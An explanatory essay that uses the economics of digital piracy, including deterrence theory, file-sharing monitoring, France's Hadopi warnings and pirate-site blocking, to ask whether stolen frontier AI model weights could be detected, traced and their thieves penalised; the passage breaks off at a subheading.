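# Can Stolen AI Model Weights Be Traced? What the Economics of Digital Piracy Predicts

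## Why model weights resemble other copied digital goods

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training and uses to produce every answer. A language model, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, converts text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights in many steps, and produces a probability for each word fragment that could come next. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are gibberish. During training, computers run text through the model, measure how far each prediction was from the fragment that followed, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Training a leading model takes tens of trillions of fragments and can last more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) compares the weights, also called parameters, to knobs. The knobs stay fixed after training, and a file listing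 their settings contains most of what the developer paid for.

To run the model, a person also needs computing hardware and the architecture, the plan that specifies which numbers are multiplied together. The architecture is easier to steal than the weights. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how to secure weights, points out that the architecture is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer", and that a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights.

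Like films, songs and computer programs, model weights cost a great deal to produce and almost nothing to copy. Economists have studied the illegal copying of such goods since the 1980s. Their work may help predict what would follow a theft of weights, particularly whether the owner would find the copy, prove where it came from and learn who took it.

### What the original costs and how large the copy is

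The thefts that matter most would be of frontier models, those at or near the most advanced capabilities of their time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's spending and computing power, estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 frontier model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $490 million to train. GPT-4, two years older, reportedly cost $78 million. The developers of the strongest models of late 2026 have not published their training costs, but Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's database to estimate that the cost of the most expensive training run grew roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026.

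The cost of a single training run understates what a developer invests in a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with only about $500 million of it going to the final runs that produced released models. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and models that were never released. Final runs took about 23% of the research computing budget at MiniMax and about 12% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. A thief who takes the finished weights benefits from all this research but does not gain the knowledge of how to build the next model.

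Training costs have kept rising. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, but that figure covers the whole business, not the cost of one model.

All this spending produces a file that fits on a hard drive. The file's size is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used for each. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion weights, which take up 700 gigabytes at four bytes each. Developers now commonly use two bytes or one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing the number of weights in their largest models, but Stanford HAI found that the counts other developers report have stayed near one trillion for three years. At two bytes each, one trillion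 weights take up two terabytes, as much as 400 films of five gigabytes each. A one-gigabit-per-second connection would transfer that much data in about four and a half hours, though a current frontier model could be several times larger.

Model weights are large for a pirated good, and their size may help the owner in a way that a song's does not. RAND expects the large size to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent.

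A sunk cost is money already spent that the spender cannot recover. The chips in a data centre are not entirely sunk, since the developer can reuse them or rent them out, but the wages, electricity and months of computing time are gone once a run ends. An older analysis by Epoch AI found that hardware made up 47–67% of the cost of developing a model, research staff 29–49% and energy only 2–6%. Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more copy, which for weights means some disk space and a few hours of network traffic. The developer has to earn back the sunk cost to pay for the next model, while a thief has no such cost to earn back and can profit at any price above the cost of running the copy.

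### Non-rival, and excludable up to a point

A good is non-rival if one person can use it without leaving less of it for others. A bicycle is rival because its owner can't use it once a thief has taken it. When a thief copies model weights, the developer can keep using its own copy to serve customers, though it may well lose money if some of them move to a cheaper service that runs on the stolen copy. People discover most thefts because something is missing. Copying weights removes nothing, so the developer has to notice the copying or come across the copy.

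A good is excludable if its owner can keep non-payers from using it. Belleflamme and Peitz (2014), in *Digital piracy*, a survey of the economic research, describe music, films, books and software as "hardly excludable". Weights fit that description only in part. A film studio that sells discs or downloads has to put the film in the customer's hands, and each customer then holds something to copy. An AI developer can sell the answers and keep the file. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, 45 reached users in this way, through an interface that accepts questions and returns answers. (Open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the file, raise no question of theft.)

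Until a copy leaks, the excludability of a closed model's weights depends mostly on how good the developer's security is. After a leak, the weights are much more like a song, in that it is hard to stop people from copying and using them. By 2024, weights had already leaked once, or twice on a looser count, from models that ranked among the best at the time. RAND describes the leaks as irreversible.

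The difference also affects who does the copying. Belleflamme and Peitz distinguish commercial piracy, in which criminal organisations copy for profit, from end-user piracy, in which consumers copy for themselves. They focus almost entirely on end-user piracy because the motive for commercial piracy is obvious. Ordinary consumers of a closed model never hold its weights, so a thief has to break into the developer's systems or already work for the developer. The suspects are therefore a much smaller and more determined group than the people who downloaded albums in 2003.

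### What protection gains and what it costs

Preventing copying, even when it is cheap, can give authors a reason to write programs, but it also keeps some people from using them. Suppose a program costs $100 to write and has three potential users, who value it at $80, $50 and $10. If anyone may copy it freely, the price falls to zero and the author, expecting to earn nothing, does not write it. Economists call this underproduction. If the law instead lets the author forbid copying, she can charge $50, sell two copies and just cover her costs. The third person then goes without a program worth $10 to her, even though her copy would have cost nothing to make, a loss called underutilisation.

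Belleflamme and Peitz present intellectual property law as an attempt to balance underproduction and underutilisation, since it reduces the first but worsens the second. Legislators therefore limit intellectual property rights in time and scope. Copyright in the European Union and the United States usually lasts for 70 years after the creator's death, and it covers the expression of an idea but not the idea itself.

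In the basic economic models of piracy, consumers gain more from cheap or free copies than producers lose in profit, so society benefits in the short run. In the long run, it could lose if producers respond by making fewer or worse products. Few economists have measured this long-run effect. Joel Waldfogel, one of those who have, built three indices of the quality of recorded music after 1999, when the file-sharing service Napster appeared. None of them fell, and two rose. Belleflamme and Peitz suggest one possible explanation, which is that digital technology cut the cost of bringing music to market at least as much as piracy cut the reward for doing so.

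The cost of making a frontier model has risen steeply, so AI developers lack the falling production costs that offset the effects of piracy in music. The short-run gain from copying is also smaller than it looks, because only the file can be copied at zero marginal cost. Every answer still takes computing power that somebody has to pay for. The public may also want protection to keep some people out. RAND treats the security of weights as a possible matter of national security because whoever holds them can use the model without restrictions or monitoring. The economists' case for tolerating some piracy assumes that the person who gets the extra copy does no harm with it, which is not a safe assumption about someone who steals a frontier model.

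### The chain from copying to penalty

Stealing weights differs from distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers and so copies abilities without obtaining the file. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six China-based firms of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns in September 2026.

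When someone does take the file, "catching the thief" turns out to be several different jobs, often for different people with different tools.

| Link | What it consists of |
|---|---|
| Copying | Someone makes an unauthorised copy. For weights this involves exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data from the owner's systems. |
| Detection | The owner notices that a theft has happened, or that an unauthorised copy exists. |
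| Identification | Someone shows that a suspect model derives from a particular original. |
| Source tracing | Someone shows which server, recipient or date the copy came from. |
| Attribution | Someone shows which person, organisation or state took or used it. |
| Penalty | A court or government makes the culprit pay. |
| Deterrence | Other would-be thieves hold back because they expect the same. |

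Suppose a film appears on file-sharing sites two weeks before its premiere. The studio hears of it within hours, and anyone who worked on the film can recognise it at a glance, so detection and identification are almost certain. Source tracing may still fail. If the studio sent identical files to forty reviewers and subcontractors, it can't tell from the leaked file whose copy got out. A different hidden mark in each file would have told the studio whose copy it was, but not whether the recipient, an assistant or a burglar had uploaded it.

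Tracing a stolen model can fail at different stages. The developer's security staff might detect two terabytes leaving the network but never see the copy again, which leaves them nothing to identify. Or they might miss the theft until a year later, when a similar model goes on sale under another name. The seller has trained it further and lets customers see only its answers, so the developer has to prove that the model was derived from its own, which is no longer obvious. Even if it succeeds and a mark in the weights leads back to one server, thirty engineers had access to that server, and perhaps an intruder did too. Some stages can also be skipped. An intelligence service could learn the thief's name from an informant without having a copy, then find that he works for a foreign government that will not hand him over.

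The early links are easy for the film and the difficulties begin in the middle, whereas the model's first link may already be its weakest. Failure at one link usually ends the matter, so the chances multiply. If detection, identification, attribution and penalty each succeed 70% of the time once the previous link has succeeded, the thief is penalized in about 24% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24). The size of the penalty also affects deterrence, but a penalty that is almost never imposed has to be very large to deter anyone.

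The catch rate is the share of unauthorised copyings after which the owner or the authorities establish who was responsible. For music it was low. Between 2003 and 2008 the industry took legal action against about 35,000 people, by Belleflamme and Peitz's count, which was a small fraction of those sharing files. The rate may have been low because copiers were hard to find, or because they were easy to find but few were worth the price of a lawsuit over some songs. The first explanation would be bad news for the owner of stolen weights. The second would hardly matter, because an owner who has lost control of a $490 million asset can afford to pursue a single case for years. However, someone who steals weights may be far better at hiding than someone who shares music.

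To tell whether a low catch rate in piracy implies a low catch rate for stolen weights, we need to know which links failed in piracy and why.

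## How a low chance of being caught weakens deterrence

Economists explain deterrence by comparing what an offender gains with what he can expect to lose. The idea goes back to Jeremy Bentham in the 18th century, but economists of piracy still use the form Becker (1968) gave it in *Crime and Punishment*. Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money.

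Suppose that copying a program is worth G to someone, that p is the probability that a court convicts him, and that F is the penalty, expressed in money. He gets G either way and pays F only after a conviction, so on average he comes out with G − pF. A risk-neutral person, meaning one who cares only about the average outcome, will not copy if

pF ≥ G, or equivalently F ≥ G/p.

To deter an offender, the expected penalty, pF, must be at least as large as the gain, G. If G is 100 and p is 2%, F must be at least 5,000. That minimum falls to 200 if p is 50% and rises to 100,000 if p is 0.1%. At the 24% calculated earlier for a chain of four links, F must be a little over four times G.

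In theory, a low chance of conviction (p) does not weaken deterrence as long as the fine (F) rises in proportion. It also saves money, because police and courts are expensive while a fine only transfers money from one person to another. *Law, Public Enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008), a survey of the field, explains the argument. A government that convicts 10% of offenders and fines them 1,000 could instead convict 2% and fine them 5,000. The expected penalty would still be 100, and the government would need far fewer police. If everyone were risk-neutral and could pay the fine, the best policy would be the highest possible fine and a low chance of conviction.

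### When a larger penalty cannot make up for a low probability

A fine cannot take more than the offender has. If a student has $1,000 and a 2% chance of being caught, the expected penalty is at most $20, so copying anything he values at more than $20 is worth the risk, however large the fine. Polinsky and Shavell use the same reasoning to explain why societies imprison robbers, who often escape and seldom have much money. Richer offenders can hide their assets with relatives or in offshore accounts. When an employee breaks the law for a company and can't pay the whole fine, the two together pay less than the full amount, so Polinsky and Shavell would make the company pay.

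The law also limits how far F can rise. Becker justified triple damages, which some US laws allow, by the chance that an offender escapes. Tripling makes up for a p of one third, but at a p of 2% a court would have to multiply the harm by 50. Many people would consider that unfair, and Becker suggests that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh, in which case p falls as F rises. Very high penalties for small offences also weaken the deterrent against larger ones, because someone who already faces the maximum for copying one song faces no extra penalty for copying more.

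US courts have imposed some very large penalties on ordinary users. A Boston University graduate student, for example, had to pay $675,000 for downloading 30 songs, or $22,500 a song (Dey, Kim and Lahiri, 2017, *Online Piracy and the “Longer Arm” of Enforcement*). For someone who values a song at a dollar, a one in 22,500 chance of that penalty should be enough to deter downloading. But deterrence depends on how likely people think the penalty is, and Belleflamme and Peitz observe that consumers regard the sanctions for copying as very remote.

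The penalty needed to deter someone also depends on his attitude to risk. In Becker's general version, a person with total wealth Y after the offence expects a satisfaction of pU(Y − F) + (1 − p)U(Y), where U is the satisfaction he gets from a given amount of wealth. He offends if this is more than he would get by staying honest. Take someone who has 10,000 and could gain 100 at a 2% risk. If his satisfaction grows with the square root of his wealth, he dislikes gambling, and a penalty of about 4,390 is enough to stop him. If it grows with the square of his wealth, he enjoys gambling, and the penalty has to be about 8,870. People with experience of the courts had long believed that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the sentence. Becker showed that, if this is right, offenders enjoy gambling, and early estimates for seven serious crimes in the United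 States suggested the same. If so, a low p weakens deterrence more than the simple formula suggests.

Delay also weakens a penalty. To someone who discounts the future at 10% a year, a fine of 5,000 due in five years is equivalent to a fine of about 3,100 today, and a 2% chance of that fine is an expected penalty of about 62. If the thief lives where no court can punish him, the expected penalty is zero even if he is identified.

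Wrongful acquittals weaken deterrence by lowering the expected penalty for copying. Wrongful convictions also weaken it, because they raise the expected penalty for staying honest and so narrow the difference between the two. In Polinsky and Shavell's formula, the offender goes ahead if his gain exceeds (1 − a − c)pF, where a is the rate of wrongful acquittals and c the rate of wrongful convictions among the people the authorities investigate. With a at 20% and c at 10%, the penalty in the first example would have to rise from 5,000 to about 7,140 to deter copying equally. A test for copied models that often flags unrelated ones would therefore weaken deterrence, besides being unfair to their developers.

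### Buying, copying or doing without

In Becker's model, an offender either commits the offence or doesn't. A consumer who could copy a product can also buy the original, and the seller can persuade him to do so by cutting the price. Ian Novos and Michael Waldman in 1984 and William Johnson in 1985 built this choice into models of copying, and Belleflamme and Peitz survey the many versions that followed. Novos and Waldman assumed that copies are as good as originals but that the cost of copying varies from person to person. Many later models assume that copying costs everyone the same and that the copy is somewhat worse. The models treat enforcement as part of the cost of a copy, usually as the expected penalty pF.

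Suppose 100 people value a program at amounts spread evenly between 0 and 100. A copy is worth 80% as much as the original because it comes without updates or support. Copying is free, but a copier has a chance p of being caught and fined 200. Supplying another original costs the seller nothing. A person who values the program at v gains v minus the price by buying it, 0.8v − 200p on average by copying it, and 0 by doing without, and picks whichever is highest.

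If copying were impossible, the seller would charge 50, sell to 50 people and earn 2,500. Now let p be 2%, so that a copy costs 4 in expected fines. At a price of 12, buying is better than copying for anyone with v − 12 > 0.8v − 4, which means a v above 40. Sixty people buy, the 35 with a v between 5 and 40 copy, and the last five do without. The seller earns 720 and can't do better, since charging 13 would lose five buyers and bring in 715. The same steps for other values of p give these results:

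| Chance of a fine | Expected cost of a copy | Best price | Buyers | Copiers | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 500 |
| 2% | 4 | 12 | 60 | 35 | 720 |
| 4% | 8 | 14 | 70 | 20 | 980 |
| 10% | 20 | 25 | 75 | 0 | 1,875 |
| 20% | 40 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 2,500 |

When the chance of being caught is 4% or less, the seller accommodates piracy by keeping the price high enough that some people prefer to copy. At 10%, it deters piracy by setting the highest price at which nobody prefers to copy. At 20%, copying is so unattractive that the seller can charge the same price as it would without piracy. Economists then call piracy "blockaded". Nobody copies or pays a fine at 10% or 20%, but the seller earns a third more at 20%. The number of copiers or convictions is therefore a poor measure of what enforcement is worth to an owner.

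Large customers can also buy some licences and copy the rest. *Copying and software pricing* (Crampes and Laffont, 2002) studies a firm that needs software for hundreds of computers and doesn't know whether an inspector will come. The more the firm dislikes risk, the larger the share it buys. If the expected cost of copying is low enough, the publisher can't sell at any price that covers its costs, and the market collapses.

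These piracy models describe the theft of frontier weights poorly in one respect. In them, a consumer can always buy the original, so he never gains more by copying it than its price, which is 12 when p is 2%. A modest fine can therefore outweigh the gain even at a fairly low p. Developers of closed AI models don't sell the weights, so no price limits what a thief gains by taking them. If the weights were worth the $490 million that Grok 4 cost to train, deterring the theft at a p of 2% would require a penalty of $24.5 billion.

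The three-way choice better fits the thief's customers, who can pay the developer for answers, pay less to a service that runs on the stolen copy, or do without. Enforcement against the service then affects the developer's prices and profits much as in the table.

### What an owner should spend on catching copiers

Governments set most penalties, but owners can pay to raise p, the chance that an offender is caught. In Becker's account of private protection, a victim weighs the harm from offences against the cost of catching offenders, and counts any fine or damages received as a gain. The cost of producing the stolen thing isn't part of this calculation. In the table, raising p from 4% to 10% adds 895 to the seller's profit, so the seller should pay up to 895 for that increase, whether the program cost 100 or 100,000 to write. Development costs matter earlier, when the author decides whether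 to write the program.

After a theft, an investigation is worth paying for if the future losses it prevents, plus any damages the developer can collect, exceed its cost. Those losses could include customers moving to a service that runs on the copy, or further thefts by people who saw the first one succeed. Money already spent on the model, such as the $490 million spent on Grok 4, is a sunk cost and can't justify an investigation. Suppose an investigation costs $20 million and raises the chance of shutting down a service that runs on the copy from 10% to 40%. If the service would otherwise take $100 million from the developer, the investigation is worth $30 million, so it justifies its cost. If a better model is due in six months and the remaining loss is only $50 million, the investigation is worth $15 million and the developer should drop it. Frontier models age quickly, so even a developer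 that can afford to pursue a case for years may soon have little reason to do so.

An owner also ignores benefits to other people. Catching a thief may protect rival developers, or members of the public he would have harmed with the model, but neither group pays for the investigation. Some private protection only moves the crime elsewhere because, as Becker points out, offenders can switch to another victim. Polinsky and Shavell's case for public enforcement also applies here. Private lawsuits work when victims know who harmed them, as they usually do in contract disputes, but society may need public investigators when the offender is hard to find.

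In music and software, some economists worry about too much private enforcement. Chen and Png (2003), in *Information Goods Pricing and Copyright Enforcement*, let a publisher respond to copying either by cutting its price or by spending more on detection, and find that detection is worse for society. A lower price lets more people use the program legally, while detection uses up resources and makes copiers worse off. Pasche (2014), in *Welfare Effects of Endogenous Copyright Enforcement*, similarly concludes that the law firms and tracking companies that pursue file-sharers for a living may choose more enforcement than is good for society. Neither argument applies easily to frontier weights, because both count the copier's enjoyment of a free song or program as a benefit. When the copier could do serious harm with stolen weights, a developer that considers only its own losses is more likely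 to spend too little on enforcement.

### Many small copiers or one large thief

A loss can be worth suing over when one person causes all of it, but not when thousands of people each cause a small part. Suppose a publisher knows the names of 10,000 people who each copied a program worth 50, and that each copy cost it a sale. It has lost 500,000, but suing them all at 2,000 per lawsuit would cost 20 million. Crampes and Laffont consider this normal for households and very small businesses, where enforcing copyright against each user costs more than the lost revenue. If one company had made all 10,000 copies, a single lawsuit costing 100,000 would have been worth bringing.

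The publisher can still make an example of a few people, and Crampes and Laffont mention random, well-publicized lawsuits as a possible strategy. With a budget of 100,000, it could sue 50 of the 10,000 copiers, or 0.5%. If each has to pay 10,000 and everyone expects the same next year, the expected penalty is 50, just enough to stop a risk-neutral copier. The publisher doesn't care which 50 it sues, so it can choose the easiest cases. The owner of a stolen frontier model can't choose, because it needs to catch one particular thief, who may be the hardest to find.

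Polinsky and Shavell (1990), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, distinguish fixed enforcement costs, which stay the same however many people offend, from variable costs, which rise with the number of offenders. Software that scans file-sharing networks is mostly a fixed cost, and a record company can spread it over millions of downloads. A tool for recognising stolen weights might cost as much to develop but be used only once in ten years. However, an AI developer would spend less on variable costs, because it has only one case to bring.

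### Penalties on users and measures against suppliers

A fine on downloaders makes copies less attractive. An owner can instead make copies harder to get by having websites removed or blocked, or by suing their operators. Dey and colleagues compare the two approaches in a model where pirate suppliers earn money from advertising and drop out when enforcement becomes too costly. Penalties on users make the copy a weaker competitor, so the producer can sell a lower-quality product. Measures against suppliers leave more people without access to a copy, which enlarges the legal market and gives the producer more reason to improve the product. Dey and colleagues conclude that action against suppliers is better for innovation and for society in the long run.

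Measures against suppliers have another advantage for stolen weights because they require fewer links of the chain. When YouTube removes a film clip at a studio's request, the studio has to show that the clip is its own but doesn't need to know who uploaded it. A hosting company could remove a file of stolen weights on the same basis. This would limit the damage without punishing anyone, though it would do little about a thief who keeps the copy on his own computers.

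### Where the probability comes from

None of these models predicts how likely an owner is to catch a copier. Crampes and Laffont treat the cost of getting caught as random and take its average and spread as given. Dey and colleagues also take the level of enforcement as given and attribute it largely to a country's politics and laws. Becker, Chen and Png, and Pasche let someone spend money to raise the chance of being caught, but they assume how much a given sum raises it. Pasche's formula requires only that the probability of detection rises with spending.

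Even if the chance of catching a thief rises with the owner's spending, it could be high or low at a given level of spending. Suppose the chance is S/(S + K), where S is the owner's spending and K measures how hard thieves are to find. The chance rises with S whatever K is, but if the owner spends $10 million, it is 91% when K is $1 million and 9% when K is $100 million. We can't determine K for model weights from economic theory, because it depends on how copies behave, what traces they leave and how well investigators can read them.

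Becker identifies some things that make offenders cheaper to catch, including technology such as fingerprinting and wiretapping, and early discovery of the offence. He cites a 1966 study of crimes in parts of Los Angeles, in which more than half the arrests came within eight hours of the crime and almost two thirds within the first week. He therefore expected the law to work better against robbery, where the victim is present, than against burglary. Copying weights is more like burglary, and is even harder to notice because nothing is missing afterwards. But in Becker's basic model the offender chooses only how many offences to commit, not how carefully to hide them, and a capable thief of weights would put a lot of effort into hiding the theft.

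The theory makes it more plausible that the catch rate for music was low because few copiers were worth suing. Polinsky and Shavell show that even a government acting in society's interest should let some offenders go, because catching them costs more than it is worth. The publisher in the example above knew the names of all 10,000 copiers but sued only 0.5% of them.

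## How pirated copies are found and what enforcement achieved

The easiest copiers to find are those who share files with strangers. BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with millions of users, splits a film or an album into small pieces that users download from one another. To get a film, a user's computer first contacts a tracker, a server that keeps a list of everyone sharing that film. The computer reports its IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and the tracker sends back the addresses of up to 200 other members of the swarm, the group sharing the file. Anyone can join a swarm, so an investigator can get these addresses the same way.

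### Watching file-sharing networks

Collecting addresses in this way takes little effort. Chothia, Cova and colleagues report in *The Unbearable Lightness of Monitoring* that they gathered 1.35 million addresses in three days in August 2009. To see who else was monitoring, they placed their own programs in 66 swarms in 2010 and 2011, 60 of which were sharing pirated films, music or software. They found 856 addresses that probably belonged to monitoring firms, because the computers behind them kept reconnecting for days and each time reported having a different half, roughly, of the file. None of these computers appeared in the six swarms sharing files that anyone may legally copy.

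Of the monitors that contacted the researchers' programs, 40% did so within three hours of the program joining the swarm, and the slowest took 33 hours. But monitors appeared only in swarms from the Top 100 lists of The Pirate Bay, a site that indexes pirated files, so someone who shared an obscure film ran little risk of being monitored.

An earlier University of Washington experiment suggests similarly thin coverage. For *Challenges and Directions for Monitoring P2P File Sharing Networks*, Piatek, Kohno and Krishnamurthy had computers request the address lists of about 55,500 swarms in August 2007. Copyright holders sent 122 complaints in response, or one for every 455 swarms. In May 2008 the researchers repeated this with about 27,500 swarms and received 281 complaints, or one for every 98. Most complaints concerned recent films and software, although the computers appeared to be downloading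 many more old works than new ones.

Trackers block anyone who sends too many requests, so monitoring firms have reason to be selective. A firm does best to use its limited requests on new releases, where copying costs the owner most. The low catch rate for file-sharers therefore depended partly on which works the owners chose to monitor.

### False accusations

All 403 complaints that Piatek and colleagues received were false, because their computers had asked for lists of addresses but had never downloaded or uploaded any part of a film or program. The monitoring firms had evidently seen the addresses on a tracker's list and checked no further. To test how weak this evidence was, the researchers also deliberately drew 18 complaints against three printers, a wireless access point and a desktop computer, none of which had taken part in file-sharing.

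The experiment doesn't measure what share of all complaints are false, because the researchers set out to attract false ones in 2008 and did not examine complaints against other people. It does show that mistakes can happen without anyone intending them. Suppose a student downloads a film in a café and closes her laptop without leaving the swarm. Her address may stay on the tracker's list for a while. If the café's network then gives that address to the next customer, he may get the complaint.

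A monitor can avoid this mistake by connecting to the suspect's computer and downloading a piece of the film from it. Piatek and colleagues estimated that this would take 10 to 100 times as much network capacity. For the swarms they followed in August 2007, it would have meant 25 terabytes of traffic in a month instead of 2.5. By 2010 some monitors connected directly to suspects, but those that Chothia and colleagues observed never requested a piece, so they had no proof that the suspect was sharing anything. These monitors also missed most users, because only 16% of the computers in the swarms accepted incoming connections in 2009, and only 7% in 2011.

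Even a correct IP address identifies only an internet connection. The internet provider has to look up which customer had the address then, and that customer may share the connection with family or with a neighbour who uses the wireless network. File-sharing networks therefore make detection very cheap, but attribution requires information from others. The median delay between a monitoring firm seeing an address and sending the complaint fell from 49 hours in 2007 to 21 hours in 2008.

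### Matching uploaded files

A website that hosts films can check every file that users upload. YouTube does this with Content ID, which compares each new video with reference copies supplied by film studios, record companies and other copyright owners. If it finds a match, the owner can block the video or take its advertising revenue. Google's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* attributes more than 99% of Content ID claims in the second half of 2023 to automatic detection. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that users disputed fewer than 1% of that year's claims. An undisputed claim is not necessarily correct, since many people won't bother to dispute a claim on a personal video.

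The number of claims also doesn't measure how many unauthorised videos the system misses, which one would need to know to judge it. TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* describes a set of unauthorised uploads from July 2024 to May 2025 that drew over 250 million views. They included Disney's new version of *Lilo & Stitch*, which more than 200,000 people watched on YouTube around the time it reached cinemas. A YouTube spokesman replied that Content ID had flagged 2.2 billion videos in a year.

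Removal requests to search engines are an even poorer measure of success. Google Search processed more than five billion of them in 2025, up from 250,000 a year about fifteen years earlier, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. Many of the requests were for pages that Google had never listed.

### Unlicensed software inside companies

A company that buys 100 licences for a design program can install it on 500 computers without outsiders noticing. Many business licences therefore allow the publisher, or an accountant it appoints, to compare the number of installations with the number of licences. These audits work only on customers, because a company that has never bought a licence has not agreed to be inspected.

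When an employee starts some programs, they send their licence number and some details of the computer to the publisher over the internet. If the same number arrives from forty offices, the publisher knows that someone has copied the program and often has a good idea where. Model weights can't send such a report. The software that runs them could, but a thief can run them with other software.

Publishers also rely on informants. BSA, a trade association of software companies, invites people to report unlicensed software at their workplace and has offered rewards for doing so. This works better when more people know about the copying. If each of 50 employees who know has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If only three people know, it is 6%. An informant can also name the person responsible, who can't be identified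 from a list of IP addresses or a licence number.

### Why investigators rarely see private copying

In each of these cases, the copier has contact with someone who has a reason to look, such as a monitor in the swarm, a website that scans uploads, or a colleague who might want the reward. Someone who copies a friend's hard drive and plays the music at home avoids all of them. The RIAA, the American record industry association, says two-thirds of music changes hands without the owners' consent, counting hard drives and copied CDs as well as file-sharing networks. The RIAA has an interest in a high number, and the figure is hard to check because nobody can count copies that never leave a private home.

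Estimates of how easily investigators find copiers come almost entirely from people who copied in public. Finding a user of a popular file-sharing swarm within three hours doesn't show that the same investigators would ever find a private copier. Some copiers also switch to less visible methods once they know they are being watched, as some did in France.

### Lawsuits and warnings against users

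Economists usually judge whether enforcement works by looking at what happens to legal sales. Comparing sales of heavily pirated films with sales of less pirated ones is misleading, because people both buy and pirate popular films more, which can make piracy appear to help sales. In *Piracy and Copyright Enforcement Mechanisms*, a review of the research, Danaher, Smith and Telang (2014) favour natural experiments, in which a new law or the closure of a website affects some people and not others. If music sales rise by 30% in a country with a new law and by 10% in similar countries without one, the law may have added about 20 percentage points. The method's reliability depends on how similar the comparison countries are, but Danaher and colleagues knew of no controlled experiment that could replace it.

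The US music industry's campaign against about 35,000 people between 2003 and 2008 was the largest attempt to deter individual users with lawsuits. Sudip Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied its first two years and found that people who shared many files reacted much more strongly than people who shared few, perhaps because they thought they were more likely to be sued. Most other studies of action against users have also found more legal sales or less piracy, though one found no effect on cinema revenue. The lawsuits were expensive and unpopular, and governments and copyright owners gradually turned to action against piracy websites instead.

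France tried a cheaper way of reaching a large number of users. Under a law of 2009, an agency called Hadopi sent a warning to anyone it detected sharing files illegally, a second warning if it detected him again, and could take legal action after a third detection. Internet providers had to give the agency the customers' names. Arnold, Darmon and colleagues (2014), in *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates*, give the numbers from October 2010 onwards:

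| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| First warnings | 2.4 million |
| Second warnings | 250,000 |
| Third warnings | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Legal actions by December 2013 | 54 |

There was one legal action for roughly every 44,000 first warnings. Far fewer people received a second warning than a first, which may have been because they stopped sharing files or because the agency didn't detect them again. The law required it to monitor at random, without singling out people it had already warned. If it had a 10% chance of detecting any given sharer in the period after a first warning, only a tenth would have received a second one even if everyone had kept sharing.

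Danaher and colleagues compared music sales on Apple's iTunes store in France with sales in other European countries and found that the law raised French sales by 20–25%. Arnold and colleagues doubt that fear of punishment was the reason. In their model, a first detection brings only a warning, so people can start sharing files without penalty and stop when warned. The chance of detection should therefore not affect whether people start, but it should make them share less, because heavy use brings the warning sooner.

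Arnold and colleagues tested the model with a survey that asked French internet users how likely they thought detection was and how much they copied. People who thought detection likely were no less inclined to share files, as the model predicted. They also didn't share fewer files, which the model did not predict. Respondents who knew many other pirates tended to switch from file-sharing networks to direct downloads and newsgroups, which Hadopi did not monitor. Arnold and colleagues conclude that the law had no substantial deterrent effect, and suggest that sales rose because of the public education and information about legal shops that came with it.

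The two findings are compatible. A survey that compares users who fear punishment with users who don't would miss any effect the law had on both groups, and people may not be truthful about breaking the law. The sales figures don't show whether people bought more music because they feared a penalty or because they had learned where to buy it. But with only 54 legal actions, the expected penalty in Becker's sense was close to zero. If the law did raise sales, either people greatly overestimated their risk of being punished or the publicity changed their habits.

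### Closing and blocking pirate sites

Police can seize the computers that run a pirate website. This removes any films stored on them, but if the site only links to films stored elsewhere, those films stay online. A court can also order internet providers to block a site. Their customers then can't reach it in the usual way, but people in other countries can still use it.

Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, and Danaher, Hersh and Smith (2025), in *From Bootleg to Binge*, studied blocks in the United Kingdom and a closure in Brazil, and compared their results with earlier work on Megaupload and Kino.to:

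| Action | What users lost | Change in legal sales or use |
|---|---|---|
| Closure of Kino.to, Germany, 2011 | One site with links to films | None |
| Closure of Megaupload, 2012 | A very large store of films | Digital film sales up 6.5–8.5% |
| Block of The Pirate Bay, UK, 2012 | Access to one site | None |
| Block of 19 sites, UK, 2013 | Access to many sites | Increase similar to 2014 |
| Block of 53 sites, UK, 2014 | Access to many more sites | Use of paid streaming up 7–12% |
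| Closure of MegaFilmesHD, Brazil, 2015 | One very convenient site with links | Netflix visits up 6% |

Megaupload held more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated files, enough for about five million films of five gigabytes each. Its closure also broke the links on many other sites. The effect on cinemas was less clear, but Christian Peukert and colleagues found that revenue shifted from smaller, independent films to blockbusters, so the closure did not help film-makers in general. Perhaps people who had watched small films illegally had also recommended them to friends who bought tickets.

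Kino.to, by contrast, only linked to films stored elsewhere. After German authorities closed it, new sites soon linked to the same films, and Kino.to's users moved to those sites. Replacing Kino.to required only a new list of links, whereas replacing Megaupload would have meant collecting a huge number of films again.

#### One blocked site or fifty-three

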